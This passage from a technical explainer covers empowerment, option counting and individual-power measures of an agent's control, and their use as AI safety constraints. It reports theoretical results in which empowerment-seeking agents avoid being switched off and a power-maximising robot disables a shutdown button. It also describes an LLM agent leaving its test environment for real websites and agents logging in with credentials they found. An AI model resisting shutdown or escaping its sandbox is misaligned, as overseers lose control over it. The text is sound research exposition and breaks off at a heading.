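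Even an accurate count of distinct routes is a poor measure of how hard they are to block. In the version with free movement, 19,683 of the 19,684 ten-step routes begin by going from S to H, so an engineer can block all but one by removing that arrow. The difficulty depends on the largest number of routes that share no arrows with each other, which equals the smallest number of arrows the engineer would have to remove to block every route.

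## Empowerment: the information an agent can put into its future

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions affects what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as something that any animal or robot might usefully seek, whatever its body or task. They noted that chimpanzees gain from high status, people from money, and Othello players from positions with many legal moves, and concluded that, all else being equal, an agent should keep its options open. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two observations has more empowerment than one with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation, which has none.

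The definition treats the world as a communication channel. In this picture, an agent can send a message to its later self only by encoding it in a sequence of *n* actions, and the later self has to read the message from a single observation after the last action. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the agent could convey this way on average.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

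Entropy measures how uncertain something is. If *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

The mutual information between the actions *A* and the later observation *S′* is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation:

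*I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. This quantity depends on how often the agent picks each sequence of actions. Empowerment uses whichever probabilities make it largest:

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′*), starting from state *s*.

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. It describes what the agent could do from *s*, so it does not depend on what the agent wants or will do.

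In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so *H*(*S′* | *A*) is zero. The other term, *H*(*S′*), is largest when every possible endpoint is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable endpoints, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013).

In the six-state example, an agent at S can be in O, A, B or C after two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. From H it can reach A, B or C in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At O its empowerment is 0 bits over any number of steps. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid being switched off. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death in the same way, because once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect.

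The standby light is still a problem after taking a logarithm. If the agent can choose among five colours as it shuts down, it has eight endpoints from S instead of four, and its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. The off hub now has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, over one step, more than H has, so the ranking reverses as it did for the count of reachable states.

Empowerment excludes some of what inflated the route counts. The last column of the table gives empowerment when the agent can later observe the whole sequence of states, not just the final one.

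| Version of the example | Ten-step action sequences from S | Bits, final state only | Bits, whole sequence of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Agent may also wait at S | 39 | 2.58 | 5.29 |
| Two actions at O that do nothing | 515 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Free movement among A, B and C | 19,684 | 2.00 | 14.26 |
| Five standby colours | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The two useless actions at O add nothing in either column, because no observation could reveal which one the agent took. Free movement adds a great deal, but only to the second column. Anyone computing empowerment still has to decide whether different routes to the same place count as different outcomes.

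### Noise

Suppose an agent at S has two buttons, one for O and one for H, and each press has the wrong effect 10% of the time. If the agent presses them equally often, both results are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Knowing which button the agent pressed reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the agent's empowerment, because no other way of dividing the presses gives more. A 10% error rate removes almost half the information because the agent cannot later tell which presses went wrong. At a 50% error rate, the buttons carry no information, although the agent can still reach both states.

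Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states the agent can bring about. By that reading, 0.53 bits corresponds to 2^0.53, or about 1.4, effective states.

Chance alone adds no empowerment. If the move from H is random, the agent has 0 bits of empowerment there, even though A, B and C are all possible. Over two steps from S it has 1 bit, because it can still choose between O and the random move from H. The number of reachable states is the same whether the move from H is random or freely chosen.

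### Why not assume random actions?

Assuming that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random can understate its control over the future, although it avoids the maximisation. Jung and colleagues give an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent picks uniformly, it almost always ends up in state 1, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) Yet the agent can choose either state with certainty. Capacity gives the right answer, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, by putting half the probability on the hundredth action.

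The error can grow as the agent looks further ahead. Another of their examples has three states and two actions, and state 3 is a trap. From state 2, the agent has two effective choices at every horizon, which is the number the maximising probabilities give. Uniformly random actions give 2 over one step but only 1.14 over five, because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

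When outcomes are noisy, finding those probabilities takes an iterative calculation. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every sequence of *n* actions the same probability.
2. For each sequence *a*, work out how far its outcomes differ from the average: *d*(*a*) = Σ over *s′* of *p*(*s′* | *a*) ln[*p*(*s′* | *a*)/*p*(*s′*)]. Here *p*(*s′*) is the overall chance of *s′* with the sequences at their current probabilities.
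3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e^*d*(*a*), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate *d*(*a*). Its average over the sequences is the current estimate of empowerment, in nats. If the estimate has barely changed since the last round, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

One round is enough for the 100 actions. The odd action has probability 0.01 and leads to a state whose overall probability is also 0.01, so step 3 multiplies the action's probability by 100, giving 1. The other 99 actions have a total probability of 0.99, which step 3 multiplies by 1/0.99, also giving 1. After rescaling, the odd action has probability one half and the other 99 share the remaining half. Noisy outcomes take more rounds. The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because a sequence that starts at zero stays at zero when multiplied.

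Empowerment takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible sequences of moves. Five possible moves over ten steps make 9.8 million sequences, and in the version Jung and colleagues use for continuous spaces, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, then extends them from where they end.

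In a continuous space with no randomness, every state has the maximum empowerment, because different actions, such as two different pushes on a pendulum, almost always lead to slightly different positions. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to such systems. Unlike a volume, empowerment does not depend on the units of measurement, but it does depend on the amount of noise, which determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

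Several groups have reduced the computation needed to calculate empowerment in continuous systems. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replaced the sampling with a formula for bell-shaped distributions. On a simulated pendulum, their empowerment values were highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, offer another efficient algorithm and relate empowerment to standard properties of dynamical systems.

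### Sensors and horizons

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment in terms of the agent's sensor readings, and their first experiment shows how much empowerment depends on the sensor. An agent on an infinite grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. After five steps it can be on any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. They then placed a box on the grid.

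| Box | Sensor reports | Five-step empowerment, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93, lowest near the box |
| Fixed | Both positions | 5.86 to 5.93, lowest near the box |
| Pushable | Agent's position only | 5.93 everywhere |
| Pushable | Both positions | 5.93 to 7.79, highest near the box |

In the last two rows, the agent has the same power over the world and only its sensor differs. The best-placed agent has about 221 distinguishable outcomes when the sensor reads both positions, but 61 when it leaves out the box's position.

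This is a problem for anyone using empowerment to judge a constraint. If the sensor in the six-state example cannot distinguish B from C, empowerment from S falls from 2 bits to 1.58, even though the agent's ability to enter C is unchanged. The figure no longer reflects the distinction the rule is about. If the states of the world are known, it is better to compute empowerment over them than over the agent's observations.

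An agent may also fail to recognise its situation. For example, it might be in either of two equally likely rooms where the same two buttons do opposite things. Its empowerment is zero if it cannot tell the rooms apart, and 1 bit in either room if it can.

Empowerment, like the size of a reachable set, depends on the horizon. Over one step, the agent has 1 bit at S, less than the 1.58 bits at H, but over two steps it has more at S. Klyubin and colleagues also mapped a maze of 100 squares. Over one step, empowerment depended only on the walls around the square. Over ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was higher in squares with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The ten-step calculation therefore reflected something about the whole layout, but a local calculation can do this only if the maze beyond the horizon resembles the part within it.

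A very long horizon is no better. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with 100 steps could get from any square to any other, so every square would have the same empowerment. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. An agent that remembers all its actions has a similar problem, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor reading.

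### Scripts and reactions

So far we have described open-loop empowerment, where the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out regardless of what happens. Closed-loop empowerment lets the agent react to what happens along the way.

Adding a light at H shows the difference. When the agent arrives, the light is green or red with equal probability. If it is green, the left button leads to A and the right button to B. If it is red, the two swap. A third button always leads to C. An agent that commits to its buttons at S can choose O, C or an even chance of A or B, which gives 1.58 bits. An agent that looks at the light first can choose any of the four endpoints, which gives 2 bits.

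Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, argue that open-loop measures are likely to understate an agent's control wherever noise can push it into something irreversible. An agent that follows a fixed list of actions across a narrow bridge in a gusty wind will probably fall, while one that corrects each stagger may get across. Their closed-loop version, process empowerment, measures control by the choice of a whole policy rather than a list of actions. In deterministic worlds it equals the open-loop value. They report that it worked better in three small, discrete test environments with noise, including a windy bridge and a race with an occasional adversary. In 2013, Salge and Polani had expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios.

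Feedback also complicates the measurement. Suppose an agent watches a coin land and then calls out the result. Its calls and the coin share 1 bit of mutual information, yet the agent has no influence over the coin. Directed information leaves out this backward flow by adding up, step by step, what the actions *so far* reveal about the *next* state:

*I*(*A* → *S*) = Σ over *t* of *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ; *S*ₜ | *S*₀, …, *S*ₜ₋₁).

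As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains, it equals ordinary mutual information when communication flows in only one direction.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of this sum over all policies that may react to the past. It is never lower than the open-loop value, because the sequence includes the final state and a script is a policy that ignores what happens. The paper calls it the most generous measure of the influence an environment allows, but shows that an assistant maximising it can prefer influence that serves none of a person's goals.

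When empowerment is used as a constraint, the closed-loop version, which lets the agent react to events, is safer. Open-loop empowerment could be low even in an environment where an agent that reacts has much more control.

### Estimating empowerment from data

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, and nobody has those probabilities for a website. Researchers have instead trained neural networks to estimate mutual information from recorded behaviour.

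Variational methods use a guesser. After seeing the outcome, it assigns a probability *q* to each action the agent might have taken. For any guesser,

*I*(*A*; *S′*) ≥ *H*(*A*) + the average of log₂ *q*(actual action | outcome).

With the two unreliable buttons, *H*(*A*) is 1 bit. A guesser that is 90% confident in the likelier button gives a bound of 0.53 bits, which is the true value. One that is 99% confident gives 0.32 bits, and one that assigns 50% to each button gives 0. Training the guesser raises the bound towards the true value, while adjusting the action probabilities searches for the maximum. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied this approach to open-loop empowerment. Gregor and colleagues extended it to the closed-loop form a year later, according to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*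 (2018). A low value from this method may mean that the agent has little influence or that the guesser is poor.

Contrastive methods train a network to match a situation and an action with the future that followed them. The network receives that future mixed with others from elsewhere in the data, and it learns to score the real one highest. If it does this better with the action than without it, the action must carry information about the future.

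### EELMA: measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used the contrastive approach to measure agents that read and write text. They wanted a way to evaluate such agents without designing tasks and scoring rules by hand. Their algorithm, EELMA, estimates *effective* empowerment, which is the average of

*I*(*a*; *s*\* | *s*)

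over the states *s* that the agent visits. Here *a* is its next action and *s*\* is its state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. There is no maximisation. The formula uses the actions the agent does take, in the proportions in which it takes them.

In the six-state example, an agent that always goes to A has an effective empowerment of zero, because its actions never vary. If someone picks its goal at random from O, A, B and C without telling the observer which, its first action can carry up to 0.81 bits. Song and colleagues got variety in a similar way, by giving the agents many different goals, so the figures also depend on the choice of goals.

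EELMA has five steps:

1. Record an agent's attempts at many tasks.
2. Sample triples from the records, each made up of an observation, the action that followed and a later observation.
3. Convert each text into a short list of numbers with a pretrained language model and a small trainable network, so that different descriptions of the same state come out similar.
4. Train two scores to pick out the real later observation from those of other attempts. One score uses the observation and the action, and the other uses the observation alone.
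5. Subtract the second score from the first and average the result.

The first score approximates the logarithm of *p*(later | now, action)/*p*(later), and the second approximates the logarithm of *p*(later | now)/*p*(later). Subtracting the second from the first cancels *p*(later) and leaves the extra information that the action provides. However, each score can have an error that depends on its inputs, and these errors may not cancel when there are only a limited number of wrong answers to compare against. The difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound, so EELMA's estimate can be too high or too low.

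The team checked it on text versions of two small games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5 × 5 grid with boxes. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, with four discs and 81 possible arrangements. The rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values of individual states was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The absolute values were less accurate. The estimated average was 0.149 bits for the grid and 0.223 bits for the Tower of Hanoi, while the calculated averages were 0.134 and 0.295 bits.

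The estimates varied with the environment as expected. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one surrounded by boxes it could move scored highest. Tower of Hanoi positions with the discs spread out scored higher than those with all the discs on one rod.

The direct calculation failed when the observations were randomly reworded, because it treats every new sentence as a new state. EELMA still worked well on the grid, but the paper's results for the Tower of Hanoi conflict. In one table, the typical error on reworded text is only 0.127 bits per state. In an appendix, the average estimate falls to 0.025 bits, compared with a true value of 0.295, which the paper calls a substantial degradation.

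### Does it track ability?

Song and colleagues' main hypothesis is that effective empowerment indicates how capable an agent is across many goals. In the two games, it rose and fell with average reward. When they stopped asking the models to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a 4 × 4 grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

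The harder tests used WebArena, a set of browsing tasks on self-contained copies of websites. Four models worked on a code-hosting site, a copy of Reddit, a shop and the shop's administration pages. Effective empowerment correlated with discounted reward (which is lower the longer a success takes) at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites. It showed no relationship with reward on the shop site, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

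With only four models per site, these correlations are fragile. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be chance. The results also look different if we count completed tasks. On the Reddit copy, for example, o3 completed the most tasks and had the lowest empowerment of these three models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment, bits |
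|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 |

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of its 106 attempts, it had left the copy of Reddit and gone to outside websites, most often the real Reddit. It reached a wide variety of pages, but none were useful for the task. The high empowerment value was therefore an error as a measure of ability, but someone relying on the model to stay inside the test environment could treat the unexpectedly high value as a sign of a breach.

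The team then tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on τ-bench, where agents use software tools to handle customer-service requests. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did reward. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, empowerment fell with size. The smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

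Simple measures of variety did worse than empowerment. The entropy of the states an agent visited had a correlation with reward of 0.16 on WebArena and −0.71 on τ-bench, compared with 0.39 and 0.71 for empowerment. The τ-bench figures rest on six data points, but the contrast makes sense, since an agent that acts erratically visits many states without controlling which ones.

One experiment comes close to using empowerment to monitor an agent's access. The team removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages and left the credentials on another page for the agent to find. GPT-4o, with one step of memory, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.154 bits when the agent typed a valid password and −0.112 bits when it typed an invalid one. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.) For usernames, the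 difference was not statistically significant. The team had not marked logging in as important for EELMA, so a monitor of this kind might flag moments when an agent gains access that its designers had not thought to list. It would first need recordings of agents gaining such access, because EELMA estimates the effects of actions from past attempts.

### Skill and scope

Effective empowerment depends on both the agent and the environment. Song and colleagues showed this by making their games harder, raising the number of boxes on a 4 × 4 grid from four to seven and the number of discs from three to five. They used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate the theoretical maximum empowerment. As the games became more complex under the same rules, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to that maximum, and their rewards fell too.

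So a low score may come from a narrow environment or from an agent that has missed many of the options in a rich one. The maximum would distinguish these cases, but calculating it requires a complete model of the environment, which is available for the Tower of Hanoi but not for a shopping site. The distinction matters when judging whether a constraint that has held so far will also hold for a more capable agent. Such an agent would find little more to do in a narrow environment, but might find many more options in a rich one. None of the three agents in the table completed more than about 17% of the tasks on any site in the web tests, so their scores are poor evidence of how much those sites would offer an agent that usually succeeds.

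Song and colleagues support the hypothesis that empowerment tracks ability with a theorem adapted from earlier work by Myers and colleagues. Under the theorem, effective empowerment is a lower limit on average reward, but only if rewards are spread evenly over states, the agent favours better actions in a particular way, and its distant future does not depend on where it is now. The six-state example violates the last condition because an agent that enters O never leaves. Any environment in which an agent can do something irreversible also violates it.

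## Counting options, and weighting them by goals

In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can choose between. Economists had already arrived at the same count by asking when one menu gives a person more freedom than another. A menu is a set of options from which the person picks exactly one. In the six-state example, the agent at S has the menu {O, A, B, C}, and the agent at H has {A, B, C}.

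The value of a longer menu depends on why the menu matters. If only the final pick matters, a menu is as good as its best option, so adding worse options changes nothing. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) distinguish this view from two reasons for wanting a longer menu. A person may value freedom of choice for its own sake, or they may want flexibility because their tastes could change or an option could disappear before they choose.

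### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered freedom alone and proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, however good or bad that option is.
2. A menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. If an option is on neither of two menus, adding it to both does not change which menu offers more freedom.

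They proved that anyone who accepts all three has to rank menus by the number of options, a principle they themselves called "naive".

The proof first shows that swapping one option for another doesn't change how much freedom a menu offers. By axiom 1, {A} and {O} offer the same freedom. By axiom 3, so do {A, B} and {O, B}, and so do {A, B, C} and {O, B, C}. A series of such swaps can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer the same freedom. The proof then shows that longer menus offer more freedom. By axiom 2, {O, A} offers more freedom than {A}. Adding B and C to both shows that {O, A, B, C} offers more than {A, B, C}, so the agent has more freedom at S than at H.

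The usual objection is that near-identical options should not count separately. Suppose one person can travel by train or in a blue car, and another can travel in a red car or a blue car. Most people would say the first person has more choice. But {train} and {red car} are equal by axiom 1, and adding the blue car to both leaves them equal by axiom 3. The problem is axiom 3, because how much choice the blue car adds depends on whether the menu already has a car. The same problem arises with the five standby colours, since the three axioms imply that a machine that can only choose the colour of its light has more freedom than an agent at H.

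### Options that somebody might want

David Kreps, an economist, offered a way to ignore duplicates in 1979. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and an option from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. He assumed that a longer menu is never worse, and that if adding an option to a menu helps, adding it to any smaller part of that menu helps too. Under those conditions, the person ranks menus as if by the sum

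*V*(menu) = Σ over possible tastes *i* of the highest *u*ᵢ(*x*) for any option *x* on the menu,

where *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of *x* to someone with taste *i*. A duplicate adds nothing to this sum, because it doesn't raise the highest value under any taste.

The tastes can be inferred without a survey. Barberà and colleagues describe how later economists used Kreps's theorem to work backwards from a ranking of menus to a list of preferences that would explain which added options improve a menu. More than one list may fit the same ranking.

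Judging options by preferences conflicts with axiom 1. Jones and Sugden considered two principles based on the preferences a reasonable person might have. Adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu, and otherwise it makes no difference. If every reasonable person prefers *x* to *y*, then adding *x* to {*y*} increases freedom, so {*x*, *y*} offers more than {*y*}. But adding *y* to {*x*} makes no difference, so {*x*, *y*} equals {*x*}, which equals {*y*} by axiom 1. Kreps's sum avoids this contradiction by giving up axiom 1, since it gives a menu with one good option a higher value than a menu with one bad option. This makes sense for flexibility but less sense for freedom, because a person with one option has no choice, however good the option is.

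Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the options that are best on the menu for at least one reasonable preference. This removes options that nobody would pick, but it keeps duplicates. Someone who wants the machine off and does not care about the light ranks all five colours as tied for best, so all five still count.

Another approach leaves some menus unranked. In work on markets, Amartya Sen assumed that one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains everything on the other. Under that rule, S still offers more than H, with or without the standby colours, and the menu of five colours cannot be compared with {A, B, C}. The rule cannot produce the reversal that the count produced, but it leaves most pairs of environments unranked.

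### Weighting options by how different they are

Another reply is to still count options but give less credit to similar ones. Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of diversity in 1992 that needs a distance between every two options. For each option *x* on the menu, the measure adds the distance from *x* to the nearest other option to the diversity of the menu without *x*. The highest of these totals is the menu's diversity. The diversity of each smaller menu is calculated the same way, down to a single option, which has a fixed value.

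*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) uses attributes instead of distances. The diversity of a set of species is the total value of the attributes that at least one species in the set has. The attribute "is a mammal" therefore counts once, whether the set has one mammal or fifty.

The table applies these measures to the standby light. For Kreps's sum, it assumes four possible tastes, each giving a value of 1 to a different one of "off", A, B and C and 0 to everything else. For Weitzman's measure, any two colours are 0.01 apart, all other pairs of options are 1 apart, and a single option has a value of 1. For the attribute measure, the attributes "off", A, B and C are worth 1 each and a colour is worth 0.01.

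| Measure | Menu at H | Off, light not modelled | Off, five colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Kreps's sum | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weitzman's diversity | 3 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Nehring and Puppe's diversity | 3 | 1 | 1.05 |

All three alternatives restore the sensible ranking, but only because the tastes, distances and values above give colours little weight, and someone has to supply those judgements. Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, apply the attribute method to the preferences of a group of decision makers. Even for that one kind of object, they offer several models, which differ in what makes a preference add to the group's diversity.

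The risk for a constraint is that a forbidden outcome may look very much like a permitted one. If C differs from B only in a detail that seemed minor to whoever chose the attributes, C adds almost nothing to the menu's diversity, even though it is the only option the rule forbids.

### Individual power

AI safety researchers also began to ask what an agent could achieve, rather than how many states it could reach. Turner and colleagues based their side-effect penalty on attainable utility, which is the most reward an agent can expect from its current situation under a given reward function. Their method keeps a separate value for each reward function and does not combine them into a measure of how much the environment offers.

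Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do combine them. They want an AI system to preserve people's power without having to learn what each person wants, so they measure a person's ability to attain any of a wide range of goals. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The person's capability *C*(*s*, *g*) for goal *g* in state *s* is

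- 1 if *s* already satisfies *g*;
- 0 if the process has ended in *s* without satisfying *g*;
- otherwise *γ* times the expected capability in the next state, where *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The expectation assumes that the person is pursuing *g* in the way a model of their behaviour predicts. Capability is therefore the probability that they will attain the goal, discounted for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

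*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ over goals *g* of *C*(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*,

with *ζ* greater than 1.

In the six-state example, suppose every state is a goal and *γ* is 0.9. An agent at S has a capability of 1 for S, 0.9 for O and H, and 0.81 for A, B and C. If *ζ* were 1, the sum would be 5.23, the discounted count of reachable states from earlier. With *ζ* = 2, the sum is 4.59, so individual power is 2.20 bits at S, compared with 1.78 bits at H and 0 at O.

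Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. They require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and to be 1 only when the goal is already satisfied. Capability in one state must also depend continuously on the capabilities in the possible next states, rise when those rise, and satisfy an independence condition like the one in standard decision theory. These axioms allow a family of formulas. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest, which multiplies the expectation by *γ*, and describe this choice as pragmatic.

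The axioms for individual power settle more of the formula:

- Power does not depend on which goals the capabilities belong to (neutrality), rises with each capability, and does not change if somebody adds an unattainable goal to the list. If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it has no effect on which state gives more power. Together these make power depend on a sum, with one term for each goal.
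- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore grow faster than in proportion to capability.
- Delaying everything equally does not change which of two states gives more power. Each term must then be a power of *C*, with an exponent above 1.
- If a person plays two unconnected games at once, their power is the sum of their power in each. This requires the logarithm.

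The preference for reliable goals separates individual power from a count. A person who can choose either of two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If each outcome instead has a probability of one half whatever they do, then with *ζ* = 2 the sum is 2 × ¼ and their power is −1 bit. Similarly, if chance alone sends the agent from H to A, B or C, power over those three goals is −1.58 bits, compared with +1.58 when the agent chooses. This symmetry is Heitzig and Potham's main reason for setting *ζ* to 2. (These figures leave out discounting and goals that the current state satisfies. If every state belongs to some goal, as Heitzig and Potham require, power is never negative.)

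Capability and power also depend on the model of the person's behaviour. A novice with a Rubik's cube has little capability for the solved arrangement, because they would not find the moves. For the same reason, adding options can reduce power. Suppose a person picks the option they want about 20 times as often as each of the others. With 19 options, they get what they want 53% of the time, and their power is 2.40 bits. With 100 options, they succeed 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.51 bits. Their empowerment rises from 4.25 to 6.64 bits, because empowerment is calculated as if the person made the best possible use of the options.

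Individual power still depends on a list, now a list of goals. The five standby colours have no effect if the list has one goal for "off", but all five count if each colour has its own goal, because the neutrality axiom treats all goals alike. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this leaves room for error and manipulation. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state a goal. The modeller would then not have to choose goals separately, but the result would still depend on how finely they divide up the states.

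They also work out what a robot that tries to increase human power would do about its own off switch. In one numerical example, it leaves a pause button working if the person has less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each step. It disables a button that would destroy it, unless the person is very unlikely to press that button, because people would permanently lose the robot's help. So a robot whose only aim is to give people more options could still break a rule that it must let people shut it down for good.

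Heitzig and Potham derive these results by analysing small models on paper. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a learning experiment in a gridworld that uses metrics of this kind. Both papers call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could go wrong.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment, which is defined without goals, to individual power, which is defined in terms of them, through a third quantity called goal revelation. Goal revelation is the average information, in bits, that an observer gains about a person's goal from watching the whole sequence of states. The observer knows beforehand that the person has one of *N* goals and considers them all equally likely.

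Suppose the four possible goals in the six-state example are O, A, B and C, and the agent always goes straight to its goal. The final state identifies the goal, so goal revelation from S is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, goal revelation is zero.

The main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

*B*(*s*) ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

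Empowerment here is the closed-loop version over the whole sequence of states. It is the most directed information that any behaviour could produce, so the person's actual behaviour cannot produce more. Goal revelation cannot exceed the directed information that the actual behaviour produces, because a goal can influence the world only through the person's actions.

The lower limit *B*(*s*) comes from individual power. The observer can guess the goal by looking at which one the person has attained. If people usually succeed, this guess is usually right, so the states must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the error rate into a number of bits:

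*B*(*s*) = log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1), where *e* = 1 − 2^*I*(*s*)/*N*.

Here *e* is the highest error rate consistent with the person's individual power, and *h*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. If *e* is at least as high as the error rate of random guessing, *B*(*s*) is zero. The formula applies only if no sequence of states satisfies two goals and no goal is satisfied at the start.

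With two goals that the person attains 90% of the time, *e* is 0.1 and *B*(*s*) is 0.53 bits. With the four goals at S, *e* is zero and all four quantities in the chain equal 2 bits.

Individual power can be larger than empowerment, and it is not part of the chain. For the two buttons that fail 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits, while individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, if *ζ* = 1 and there is no discounting.

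Goal revelation can fall short of log₂ *N* because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours lead to the same states. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. The gap between goal revelation and empowerment consists of influence that the person never uses and random variation in their actions that is unrelated to their goal. An agent that pursues each goal in a fixed way has no random variation, so all the information in its actions is about its goal.

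### Nine useless bits

A large gap can indicate that most of the person's influence is worthless to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person in a hub who has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. There is also a board with seven switches, which is irrelevant to all four goals. A robot can either make the board work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the board.

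If the board works, at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or wait. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or stay in the hub throughout. That gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| | Board works | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole sequence of states | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
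| Empowerment, final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Probability of attaining the goal | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore block every room they might want to enter. Counting only final states does not help, since the person could leave the board in 64 positions, whereas opening the rooms would give them only five places to end up. Adding switches or steps can make this gap as large as we like. The person could use the board to signal which room they want, but this would raise goal revelation to 2 bits at most, and they would still be stuck in the hub.

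This makes precise the earlier complaint about giving someone a vast number of ways to rearrange sand. The example is artificial, but the mismatch it relies on is common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies, so most distinctions in a detailed model of the world are irrelevant to human goals.

### Revealing a goal without attaining it

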